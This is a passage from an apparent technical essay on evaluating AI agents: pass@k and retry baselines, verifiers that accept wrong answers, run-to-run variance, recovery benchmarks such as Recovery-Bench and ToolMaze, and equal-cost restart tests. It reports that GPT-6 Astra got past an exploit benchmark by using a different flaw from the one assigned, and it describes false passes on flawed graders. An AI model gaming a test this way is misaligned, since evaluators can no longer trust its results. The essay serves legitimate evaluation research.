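Chen and colleagues tested how well a model could select among its own samples, using a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted the sample with the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to select one. For a further third of the problems, then, the model had generated a correct program but had not given it the highest average probability. A current agent that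 writes and runs its own tests should close more of this gap.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. Without the checking script, the owner of the web service can't reach the pass@k rate. The owner has to pick one of the finished repairs at random, which gives the same success rate as a single attempt.

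A flawed verifier often does more harm than its error rate suggests. Suppose that 5% of an agent's episodes really repair the service, and another 5% only leave behind an old saved copy of the site's front page, which the checking script wrongly accepts. The owner restarts the agent until the script passes. Within twenty attempts, the script will pass 88% of the time, but the service will really work only 44% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the script will always pass eventually, but the repair will be genuine only half the time, because each pass is equally likely to be real or fake. An agent that succeeds in 60% of single attempts is therefore better than this one, however often the owner restarts it.

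Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this happens in practice. They had models generate usually at least 200 solutions to each problem in Chen and colleagues' test set, and used the original unit tests as the verifier. They then ran much more thorough tests on the solutions that passed. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first tests but failed the second. Several did this so often that even unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

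They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer that passes does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even when computing was free. For a weak enough model and great enough harm, the best number was zero. This is again because tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. With some models, such as Code Llama, false passes rose much more slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile.

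These models are now old, and the problems were short Python functions, so the exact numbers won't carry over. The ceiling will still apply, because it follows from arithmetic whenever a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Only a verifier that never accepts them, such as a proof checker, removes it. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers is less of a problem, because the user can keep trying until one is accepted.

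Some verifiers are still unreliable in 2026. On SEC-bench Pro, where a model has to find a particular flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably tell whether a crash came from the intended part of the code. The company had already published results that relied on this grader, and has since added a second agent to investigate each crash. On another hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one and broke in with that. This would satisfy someone who wanted the program hacked by any means, but it was a false pass as evidence that the model could exploit the intended flaw. Running more attempts gives a model more chances to find such routes.

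### How much identical episodes differ

Retries can help only if episodes differ. Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of how much they differ, using 60,000 trajectories from three openly available models, each in two harnesses. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the twelve combinations, with nothing changed between runs.

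The overall score still varied, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the combination. Since most papers run each task once, a new agent that beats an old one by two or three points may have done so entirely by luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator typically needs nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one point.

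Results on individual tasks vary much more between attempts than the total score does, because a lucky success on one task often offsets an unlucky failure on another. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on average in the harness used to train it. In five attempts, it succeeded at least once on 52.9% of tasks but every time on only 15.5%. On about 37% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

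Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Tiny differences in how hardware carries out calculations can change a word, and later words depend on earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run, it assumed it knew which file to look in and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. As in the second agent's twentieth episode, the success came from a better first move. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

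The baseline also depends on temperature. In the study's simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts, k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures produce more varied samples and only one has to work. A fair baseline therefore needs its own tuning, since reusing a temperature tuned for single attempts will underestimate what retries can do.

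### The values of k that developers report

AI developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and the success rates they report depend heavily on their choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per task. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, 46% in twelve and 79% in thirty.

Developers' scoring methods in 2025 varied by subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing methods, lists pass@12 for capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string), pass@5 for long virology questions, and often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, it lists consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers. Unlike pass@k,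 consensus scoring needs no verifier, so a user could obtain the same result.

Two accounts of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, disagree about what the number 30 means. AI World reports that the model reached about 100% on pass@30, "eventually getting there given enough tries". *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a pass@1 of 1.00 for Opus 4.6, estimated from 30 trials per challenge. A pass@30 of 99% on a challenge requires a success rate of only 14% per attempt, while a pass@1 of 1.00 over 30 trials means that the model practically never failed. The second account is more credible because it gives the number of trials for each model and a page reference to the card. The two measures are easy to confuse because a card may mention 30 trials as the number used to estimate a success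 rate (n) or as the number of chances the model had (k).

Anthropic's more recent results tend to be for single attempts. According to *Section 3* of the same summary, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 at pass@1 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Digital Applied (2026) reports that coding scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted.

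OpenAI used different rules for scoring repeated attempts in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. For SRE-Bench, it reports both pass@1 and pass@4 and counts the text generated in all four attempts toward the cost, which is good practice, but it does not explain why it chose four. For ExploitBench, it follows the benchmark's own scoring, which gives full credit if any of five attempts takes complete control of the program and otherwise combines the partial achievements of all five. This can be more generous than pass@5 because an agent can get credit for a set of achievements that it never managed in any one attempt.

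OpenAI's card also includes an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, in which Astra solved 9 of 10 long hacking scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms. Publishing both figures helps because the meaning of "at least once" depends on the number of attempts.

OpenAI in effect uses pass^k when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. If attackers are allowed n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. It fails if even one attempt works, and the attacker's pass@k measures the chance of that.

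The reasons that developers do give mostly concern benchmarks that have become too easy. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set because models had saturated it: scores were too close to the maximum to show progress. Anthropic declared Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" on similar grounds, as quoted by AI World. Benchmarks saturate sooner when k is higher. On SRE-Bench, Astra has twelve percentage points left to gain at pass@1 but less than one at pass@4.

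When the purpose is to judge what an agent could do in the world, k should be based on the number of attempts the user or attacker could really make, in line with the setting view, rather than on saturation or custom. No single value suits every reader, so evaluators should publish n and c for each task. Anyone can then calculate the baseline for the number of attempts that applies to them, as long as that number is well below n.

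## Testing recovery inside a single episode

The retry baseline measures what restarts alone would achieve. To measure what an agent can do without restarts, the evaluator has to let it fail, leave the consequences in place and see whether it still finishes the task. A single success rate from this test is weak evidence about recovery, because an agent can also score badly when the task was too hard for it anyway or the way around the obstacle was hard to find. Most of the design work goes into comparisons that rule out these explanations.

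### From an obstacle to a score

The evaluator starts by choosing an obstacle with a known way round it. For the web service, the evaluator moves the configuration file, then checks that someone with the agent's tools and permissions can find it and restore the service. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a more thorough method in *When Tools Fail*. They build each task in their benchmark, ToolMaze, as a graph of tool calls and list every valid route through it before any agent starts, so they know whether a detour exists and how many calls the shortest one takes.

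Next, the agent has to reach a failed state, which must be the same for every comparison. The evaluator can cause the failure, for example by disabling a tool as soon as the agent calls it, or can collect and save real failures. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, rebuilds a past state by resetting the environment and replaying the agent's saved actions up to a chosen step. This works only if the same actions lead to the same state, which the evaluator should check.

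The evaluator should also decide in advance which moment to save. *Lost in Recovery* marks the error in each failed run once, before running any comparison, so the results can't influence the choice. But saving only failed runs leaves out the runs in which the agent recovered. A better rule for the web service would be to save the server five steps after the first "no such file" error, whatever the agent does later.

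The evaluator then branches from the saved state into two arms, one in which the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and one in which it does not. Two further arms start from a clean server. Suppose that the agent had created an empty file at the documented path by the time the evaluator saved the state:

| Arm | Server at the start | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Clean, with the file at the documented path | The task |
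| Fresh start | Clean, with the file moved | The task |
| Same state without memory | File moved, empty file at the documented path | The task |
| Same state with memory | File moved, empty file at the documented path | The task and everything it did and saw before |

Suppose that over many tasks of this kind the agent succeeds 80% of the time with no obstacle and, with the obstacle, 65% from a fresh start, 50% from the failed state without memory of the failed attempt, and 60% from that state with memory. The obstacle then lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, and starting from the failed state lowers it by another 15. Remembering the failed attempt raises it by 10.

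The arm with memory is the real continuation of the episode, so its 60% is the rate of in-episode recovery. The 10 points are the best evidence of adaptation, because these two arms differ only in the agent's record of its failure. They may understate it, though. An agent without memory can open the documented path, find an empty file and work out the problem again. For a fair comparison, every arm needs the same harness and the same number of remaining steps. (Whether a fresh start would have been a better use of the money is a separate question.)

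Throughout the episode, the agent must get no outside signal of success or failure. It can see whatever the server shows it, but nobody tells it that its last repair failed or gives it extra time because of that failure. To diagnose failures, *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gives an agent that fails a task either ten more rounds or a hint about what is wrong with the tools. If the hint helps much more than the rounds, the agent needed a diagnosis rather than more time. This is useful, but a verifier had to identify the failures first, so success in the extra rounds is not unaided recovery. *Lost in Recovery* has a similar limitation when it counts a state as recovered if any of K continuations succeeds, which is pass@k from a failed state.

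Finally, the evaluator scores whether the agent completed the task and compares the result with its result on the same task without the obstacle. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) pairs every run that contains a fault with a clean run that uses the same random seed. In its main study of two small open models, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of clean runs and 39.0% of runs with a fault. But the agents could not do some of the tasks even without a fault. Among pairs whose clean run succeeded, 46.7% of the runs with a fault succeeded, which is a better measure of recovery.

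Even that figure can understate recovery if the agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, independently in each run, and the fault does no harm. Its success rate with the fault, counting only pairs whose clean run succeeded, would still be 80%. An evaluator should therefore run the clean version twice and use the second run's success rate on tasks where the first succeeded as the standard for perfect recovery.

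Scoring only whether the agent got past the immediate problem is not enough, because getting past it may not improve the final score. *Sentry* tests software that detects failures and advises the agent. It compared 200 pairs of branches, each pair starting from a moment when the software called for intervention, with advice given in only one branch. Advice raised the share of problems that the software itself judged resolved from 33.5% to 60.5%. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101, and worse in 25.

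### What Recovery-Bench measured

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve through a computer's command line, and kept only the failed attempts. It then put stronger models into the environments that GPT-4o-mini had left behind, with a record of its actions, and asked them to finish the tasks.

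The models averaged 26.3% from clean starts on the original benchmark and 11.2% from the failed states, a relative drop of 57%. The ranking also changed, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first, at 34.8%, to third, and GPT-5, which scored only 20.2% from clean starts, coming first from failed states. The workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes that resilience to a polluted context is a distinct measure of a model's performance.

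But the two averages cover different tasks. The 26.3% is for Terminal-Bench as a whole, and the 11.2% is for tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed, which are presumably harder. Letta gives no clean-start score for the harder tasks, so one can only bound the effect of this difference. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had solved 10% of the tasks and the other models had solved them too. The other models would then average 18.1% from clean starts on the rest, and the selection of tasks would explain about 8 of the 15 points. It could explain the entire drop only if GPT-4o-mini had solved at least 17% of the tasks. So the failed states probably lowered scores, but quite possibly by much less than 15 points.

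The change in ranking is harder to attribute to task selection. Claude 4 Sonnet led GPT-5 by 14.6 points from clean starts. Task selection alone could remove that lead only if, on at least 14.6% of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini and Claude succeeded and GPT-5 failed. It would be strange for GPT-5 to fail so many tasks that a much weaker model could do. Chance could still explain the change, since close ranks can change from one run to the next.

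Letta also varied what the new model received. Starting in the failed environment with no explanation already lowered scores. Adding a summary of GPT-4o-mini's actions lowered them further, and adding the full list of actions lowered them most. All three conditions began from GPT-4o-mini's failures, so task selection can't explain the differences between them, and this ordering is the study's most reliable finding. In terms of the arms above, memory had a negative value. A model that reads pages of confidently issued wrong commands may continue with the same approach.

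But the memory recorded someone else's mistakes, which the models might never have made themselves. An advantage is that every model faces identical failures, but the task is closer to taking over someone else's failed work than to recovering from one's own error. An agent's own record may be more useful to it, because it has access to its reasons for trying each step. It may also be more harmful, if the agent tends to repeat the reasoning that caused the error.

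All these models are now old. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, from 12 of Recovery-Bench's failed states. When the researchers chose the recovery action based on one trial of each action, the success rates were about 1% for Luna, 5% for Terra and 8% for Sol. These rates are poor evidence that recovery has not improved in a year, because 487 of the 864 episodes ended when the model did not follow the experiment's protocol, and most never reached the verifier.

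### When a tool stops working

Failures can also come from outside the agent. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests recovery from such failures with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question has at least two known solutions that share no functions. For instance, an agent can find the employees who report to a manager called Shelley by calling one function that does the whole task, or by looking up Shelley's employee number with one function and passing it to another.

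The agent searches the library, reads the documentation and writes code that calls the functions. The functions have uninformative names, so the agent can't rely on names it saw in training. As soon as it tries a function that could lead to the right answer, the harness replaces that function with one that always fails and returns an instruction to try a different function. The verifier compares the final answer with the correct result from the database.

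| Model | Success without the failure | Success with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Both columns cover the same questions, unlike the averages in Recovery-Bench, so a difference in questions can't explain the drops. Each model lost between 36% and 45% of its successes, even though the error message could hardly have been more explicit.

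It is less clear that the models failed to adapt. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, with no search, the failure lowered its success rate very little. With 81 functions to choose from, its success rate under failure fell below 40%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the second route. An evaluator could measure this separately by deleting the first function before the episode starts, which is the fresh-start arm. If the agent does just as badly then, it has trouble with the second route rather than with recovering from an error.

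*Hell or High Water* also predates most reasoning models. ToolMaze, from June 2026, tests newer ones and classifies failures as visible or silent and as temporary or permanent. A visible failure produces an error message, while a silent one returns a plausible but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Without failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 70% to 77% of the tasks. They completed an average of 22% to 31% across the four kinds of failure.

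A prompt that warned the models about faulty tools and described ways to recover raised their completion rate to between 42% and 46%. On visible errors that clear after one call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 49% to 75.5%, almost its normal rate. It could evidently handle such errors but often didn't unless it had been warned to expect them. Without the warning, Claude and Gemini completed fewer than 10% of tasks with silent failures, presumably because an agent has no reason to look for another route until it notices something is wrong.

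On easy tasks, the strongest models recover from tool errors too reliably for a test to show much improvement. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and tested whether advice about recovery helped. GPT-4o mini improved with a revised version of the advice, but Sol and Claude already completed the recoverable cases without it. The tasks were simple because the prompts supplied the text that the agents had to file. Recovery depends on how visible the error is and how hard the alternative is to find, so neither the failures in ToolMaze nor the successes in *AgentFaultBench* can be generalized to all tool errors.

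### Branching from an interruption or a false observation

*ContinuityBench* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent losing its memory partway through a task. It runs the agent once without interruption, then runs the same task again, stops at a chosen point and resumes from the current state of the environment. The resumed agent gets either no account of the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full list of actions. The experiments used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three existing benchmarks and kept each benchmark's own verifier.

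Interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Both conditions use the same tasks, so the comparison avoids Recovery-Bench's selection problem. But the half-finished work the agent inherits may contain no errors, so the drop measures trouble with resuming work, which is only one part of recovering from a failure.

The summary did better than the summary plus full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. This is weak evidence that summaries are better, since a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 flips about a quarter of the time. It fits with Letta's finding that a full record can hurt. The researchers also read the traces and found agents that overcorrected in response to the fuller account. An evaluator who tests only a full-history arm might therefore conclude that memory is useless when a shorter version would have helped.

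*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) has the cleanest branching. It tests Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness shows the agent an outdated observation, such as the room two actions earlier. The room itself does not change. Up to four actions later, the researchers split the run in two. In one branch the agent carries on, and in the other the harness makes it look around again and shows it the current observation, which the paper calls a refresh. Both branches have identical histories up to that point and the model always picks its most likely output, so any difference in the result comes from the refresh.

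This design shows both the failures that a refresh fixes and the successes that it undoes, while an average shows only the net change. Xiao and colleagues call these rescues and harms. On 106 tasks with an outdated observation, an immediate refresh produced 17 rescues and 10 harms. When nothing was wrong, it produced 2 rescues and 6 harms. An evaluator who counted only successes after a refresh would credit the refresh with many tasks that the agent would have completed anyway.

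They then trained a simple program to decide when a refresh was worth the risk and tested it on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, as the program turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures across 300 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.67 to 5.67 points. Almost all of the gain came from episodes where observations were two actions out of date, in which success rose from 60% to 69%. A cruder program that refreshed whenever something looked abnormal gained 2 points while refreshing about as often, and the study doesn't clearly show which program is better.

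In an additional control, the researchers had the agent look around but hid what it saw. In one set of tasks, the full refresh rescued ten, and the refresh with hidden content rescued eight of the same ten. The new information was therefore mostly unnecessary, which makes it harder to say why a refresh helps. Perhaps the extra step was enough to get the agent out of a pattern it was stuck in, as Ashby's random switching did for his magnets. For the moved configuration file, a matching control would replace the "no such file" message with a bare notice that the command had finished. An agent that finds the file just as often without the message has recovered, but not by using the information in the message.

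The study is good evidence about how to run such a test, but it covers only one small model and one simulated world, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do. The harness also controlled when to look again, so any rescue is partly due to the harness.

### Counting only which option wins

Branching lets an evaluator compare several ways to recover from one failed state, such as retrying, checking the current result or handing over to another agent. Evaluators often test whether the comparison is stable by running it twice and checking whether the same options win. Options that tie for best all count as winners. Xu and colleagues show that this measure, called set agreement, can be high even when every option fails, because the options then all tie.

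Take two options that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and another two that succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. After one trial of each option, the possible results are:

| Result | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first option succeeds | 18% | 18% |
| Only the second option succeeds | 8% | 8% |
| Both succeed | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail | 2% | 72% |

An evaluator who records only the winner can't distinguish recovery that nearly always works from recovery that hardly ever works. In both cases, the first option wins 18% of the time, the second wins 8% of the time, and they tie 74% of the time.

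More trials don't help distinguish a pair of options with success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 from a pair with 0.2 and 0.1 if the evaluator sees only which option wins each round. Relabeling the first pair's successes as failures and its failures as successes gives success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and swapping the two options then gives the second pair. The first option's lead over the second stays the same in every round, so the sequence of winners is also the same, and no analysis of that sequence can tell the pairs apart.

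The remedy is to report the overall success rate as well, which is 85% for the first pair and 15% for the second. The overall rate and the gap between the options together determine both probabilities. Rescue and harm rates are ambiguous in the same way. If the two branches vary independently, an intervention that raises success from 80% to 90% and one that raises it from 10% to 20% both produce 18% rescues and 8% harms. Xiao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by publishing the success rates of both branches.

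Xu and colleagues observed this in their runs from Recovery-Bench's failed states, where Luna's winners matched in 85.4% of comparisons but its success rate was 1.4%. In every match, all the options had failed both times. Choosing models and actions by agreement succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average result.

### How such tests go wrong

The most basic mistake is to use an obstacle that the agent cannot get around. An agent that investigates and correctly reports that the task is impossible then gets the same zero as one that repeats a command until its steps run out. When *Hell or High Water* offered only useless functions, Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up than Qwen 2.5, which generally kept going. ToolMaze includes tasks with a single route and counts a graceful stop as success if that route is permanently blocked. This scoring is fair, but stopping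 and finding another route are different abilities, so evaluators should report them separately.

An agent may also never encounter the obstacle, as happened to the second agent in its twentieth episode. ToolMaze deals with this by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent calls first.

If the obstacle clears by itself, the test rewards persistence. In *Beyond Function Calling*, agents most often responded to a first failed call by trying the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. This habit looks like skill when errors are temporary. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides its training episodes into those where retrying can work, those where the agent must switch tools and those where nothing will work. In its random failures, the same tool never fails more than twice in a row, so an agent that simply repeats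 failed calls gets through by the third try. Only a permanent block shows whether the agent would ever try something else. In ToolMaze, even with the warning, agents recovered from 81% of visible errors that cleared but only 38% of those that didn't, a difference that averaging the two would hide.

Retries can also happen where the evaluator doesn't see them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several popular agent frameworks with built-in handling of failed tools. A plugin for Google's framework, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what to reconsider. If the harness sends a request three times and shows the model only the final success, the trajectory contains no failure, and the agent gets credit for a run without errors. Evaluators can catch this by counting the requests that reach the outside service. Sah and colleagues monitored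 these requests and found that simple automatic retries caused duplicate effects, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials where the confirmation of a completed action had gone missing.

A harness can greatly change measured recovery even when its retries are visible. In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan added a process to the harness that refines the agent's approach every few steps and diagnoses the cause when progress stalls. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 46.3% to 88.1%. The score of the small model Qwen-3-8B rose from 35.1% to 75.4%, well above GPT-5's score without the added process.

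The last common problem is too few tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% without memory and 60% with it, an evaluator needs about 390 independent runs in each arm. Pairing runs across the arms can reduce this number, but only pairs with different results help show which arm is better. Even if all of those favor the same arm, the evaluator needs at least six to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Xiao and colleagues had 13 pairs with different results in 300 episodes. Repeating runs from the same failed state gives a better estimate for that state but does not add new states. Xu and colleagues' 864 episodes came from 12 states, so the sample size for measuring how a model recovers in general is 12.

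## Comparing one long episode with many fresh starts at equal cost

Recovering from a failure can cost more than starting over. If an agent needs 150 steps to undo a bad start, the same number of steps might have been enough for three fresh episodes, one of which began better. An evaluator can compare the two approaches by giving each the same budget and measuring its success rate.

### The equal-cost test

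Let F(t) be the probability that an episode has succeeded by step t. With a budget of B steps, one long episode succeeds with probability F(B). The same budget also pays for k independent episodes of B/k steps each, and the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

The evaluator calculates both probabilities for each task and only then averages over tasks.

Suppose that, averaged over a benchmark, an agent succeeds within 50 steps 20% of the time and within 200 steps 45% of the time. Instead of one 200-step episode, it could use the same number of steps for four fresh 50-step episodes. By the retry baseline calculation, the four episodes solve 59% of tasks if all tasks are equally hard for the agent, but only 44% if half are impossible for it and the rest are equally hard. The long episode therefore solves 14 percentage points fewer tasks in the first case and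 about 1 point more in the second.

Averages can also make an agent seem to get worse as an episode goes on when it hasn't. In this example, the agent solves 20% of tasks in its first 50 steps, but after that only about 12% of the remaining tasks per 50 steps. On the benchmark where half of the tasks are impossible, an agent whose chance of solving each task never changed would show nearly the same decline, because as it solves the possible tasks, the impossible ones make up more of what remains.

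Running the short episodes separately is safer than running only the long ones and noting which had succeeded by step 50. The second method saves money and works if the agent behaves the same way under either limit, but an agent that knows it has only 50 steps may explore less and commit sooner.

The same number of steps can also cost different amounts. A model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, one 200-step episode processes nearly four times as much text as four 50-step episodes. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the difference. Fresh starts also add costs, such as restoring the server. Where possible, the evaluator should set the budget in dollars.

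### When restarting pays

In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analyzed when to restart algorithms that always find the right answer but take a random amount of time. Abandoning a long run and starting again may be faster than letting it finish. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to stop every run at the same cutoff (*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*, 2025). For unknown distributions, they gave a schedule of mostly short runs with occasional longer ones. The schedule's expected running time exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor (*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*, 2023).

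Whether one long episode or many fresh starts is more likely to succeed depends on how the chance of success at the next step, given no success so far, changes during an episode. If that chance is constant, a step in an old episode is as likely to succeed as a step in a new one, so every way of dividing the budget gives the same overall chance of success. If it falls as an episode goes on, fresh starts are more likely to succeed because they use the whole budget on early steps, where the chance is highest. If it rises, one long episode is more likely to succeed.

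For the web service, suppose that in half of its episodes the agent decides early on that the network is the cause and never reconsiders. In the other half, it finds the moved file and finishes within 50 steps. Then F(50) and F(200) are both 50%, because the extra 150 steps don't rescue any of the stuck episodes, while at least one of four fresh 50-step starts succeeds 94% of the time.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, derive similar results for mathematical proofs by treating finding a strategy and carrying it out as separate steps. They divide the budget into blocks and assume that the chance of finding a strategy is the same in each. If a model can always finish the proof in the block where it finds a strategy, all ways of splitting the budget into attempts do equally well. If some strategies fail however long the model pursues them, many short attempts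 are best. If strategies are rare and take time to carry out, one long attempt is best.

Even where restarts help, the gain can be modest. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) estimated the best restart times for a program that solves logic problems and found an average speedup factor of 1.39. If a task always takes the same time, restarting only wastes the work already done.

The main risk in the equal-cost test is that the short episodes may be too short for any solution. If every possible repair of the web service takes at least 60 steps, F(50) is zero and no number of 50-step episodes will succeed. A win for the long episode would then show only that the evaluator chose a bad cutoff. The evaluator should try several divisions of the budget, such as two episodes of 100 steps, four of 50 and ten of 20, and use the best as the retry baseline. It is best to choose the division on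 one set of tasks and test it on another, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### Winning without learning

A long episode can outperform even the best division into fresh attempts when the agent learns nothing from its failures. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each try at a step succeeds 80% of the time, regardless of what happened before. A fresh attempt ends at the first failed step. In the long episode, the environment keeps all completed steps and allows a second try at any step that fails.

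| Arrangement | Chance of success | Average number of step-tries |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no second tries | 10.7% | 4.5 |
| Up to ten fresh attempts, stopping at the first success | 67.9% | 28 |
| One episode with a second try at each step | 66.5% | 10 |

The long episode succeeds about as often as ten fresh attempts, with roughly a third of the work. The same work, about ten tries at individual steps, would cover only two or three fresh attempts, with a 20% to 29% chance that at least one succeeds. The long episode does much better because the agent retries only the step that failed. This is still brute force, since its second try at a step is no better than its first.

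Removing the agent's memory after every failure while keeping the state the same, as in one arm of the branching test, separates the effect of kept progress from that of learning. If the episode still succeeds 66.5% of the time without memory, kept progress explains the whole advantage. If memory raises the success rate of second tries from 80% to 95%, the full episode succeeds 90% of the time, and the extra 24 points are due to learning.

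The agent in the control still needs to know which steps are complete. Otherwise it will use part of its budget working that out, and the evaluator will mistake the resulting disadvantage for the value of learning. Giving the agent a neutral list of completed steps, with no mention of failed tries, avoids this.

### More attempts or deeper ones

Evaluators can measure both approaches together by varying the number of episodes and the maximum length of each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent episodes succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. For each T, they run n episodes, count the successes and apply the usual pass@k formula.

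Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old open model, on questions it could research with a search tool. Each search returned one of ten paragraphs. They ran 64 episodes per question at each of several search limits, from zero to five. The most relevant questions are 100 two-step ones of the form "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. They argue that no number of one-search attempts can make up for the missing second search.

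That holds in principle, but their own results show that such a barrier often fails. With 64 one-search attempts at each question, the model answered 67 of the 100 questions correctly at least once. It answered only 3 with no search, so it rarely knew the answers already. Perhaps it combined one paragraph with a guess, or its single search happened to return the second paragraph too, which is plausible with only ten to choose from. Allowing two searches raised the number to 76, and five raised it to 77.

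Comparing cells with similar total numbers of searches gives a rough equal-cost test:

| Total searches allowed | One search per attempt | Five searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 49.2% (4 attempts) | 36.3% (1 attempt) |
| 16 or 20 | 60.9% (16 attempts) | 53.5% (4 attempts) |
| 64 or 80 | 67.0% (64 attempts) | 67.5% (16 attempts) |

Fresh starts do better at small budgets, even on questions designed to need two searches. Their advantage disappears at the largest budget, presumably because they have already solved the questions that one search can answer. The comparison is imperfect because the five-search attempts have a slightly larger allowance, and the budgets limit searches but not how much text the model writes.

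The study mainly tested whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, training raised the number of solvable two-step questions from 77 to 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do.

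This is weak evidence. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Some questions will also change between solvable and unsolvable by luck, because a question that a model answers correctly in 1% of attempts has only a 47% chance of counting as solvable after 64 attempts. The comparison with a copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions is stronger evidence. The rewarded model solved nine questions that the copy did not and missed one that the copy solved, and ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 2% of the time.

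Zhai and colleagues also prove that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as T rises, assuming that an agent leaves spare rounds unused. The untrained model didn't do this, and its single-attempt success rate on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five.

### Why continuing can hurt

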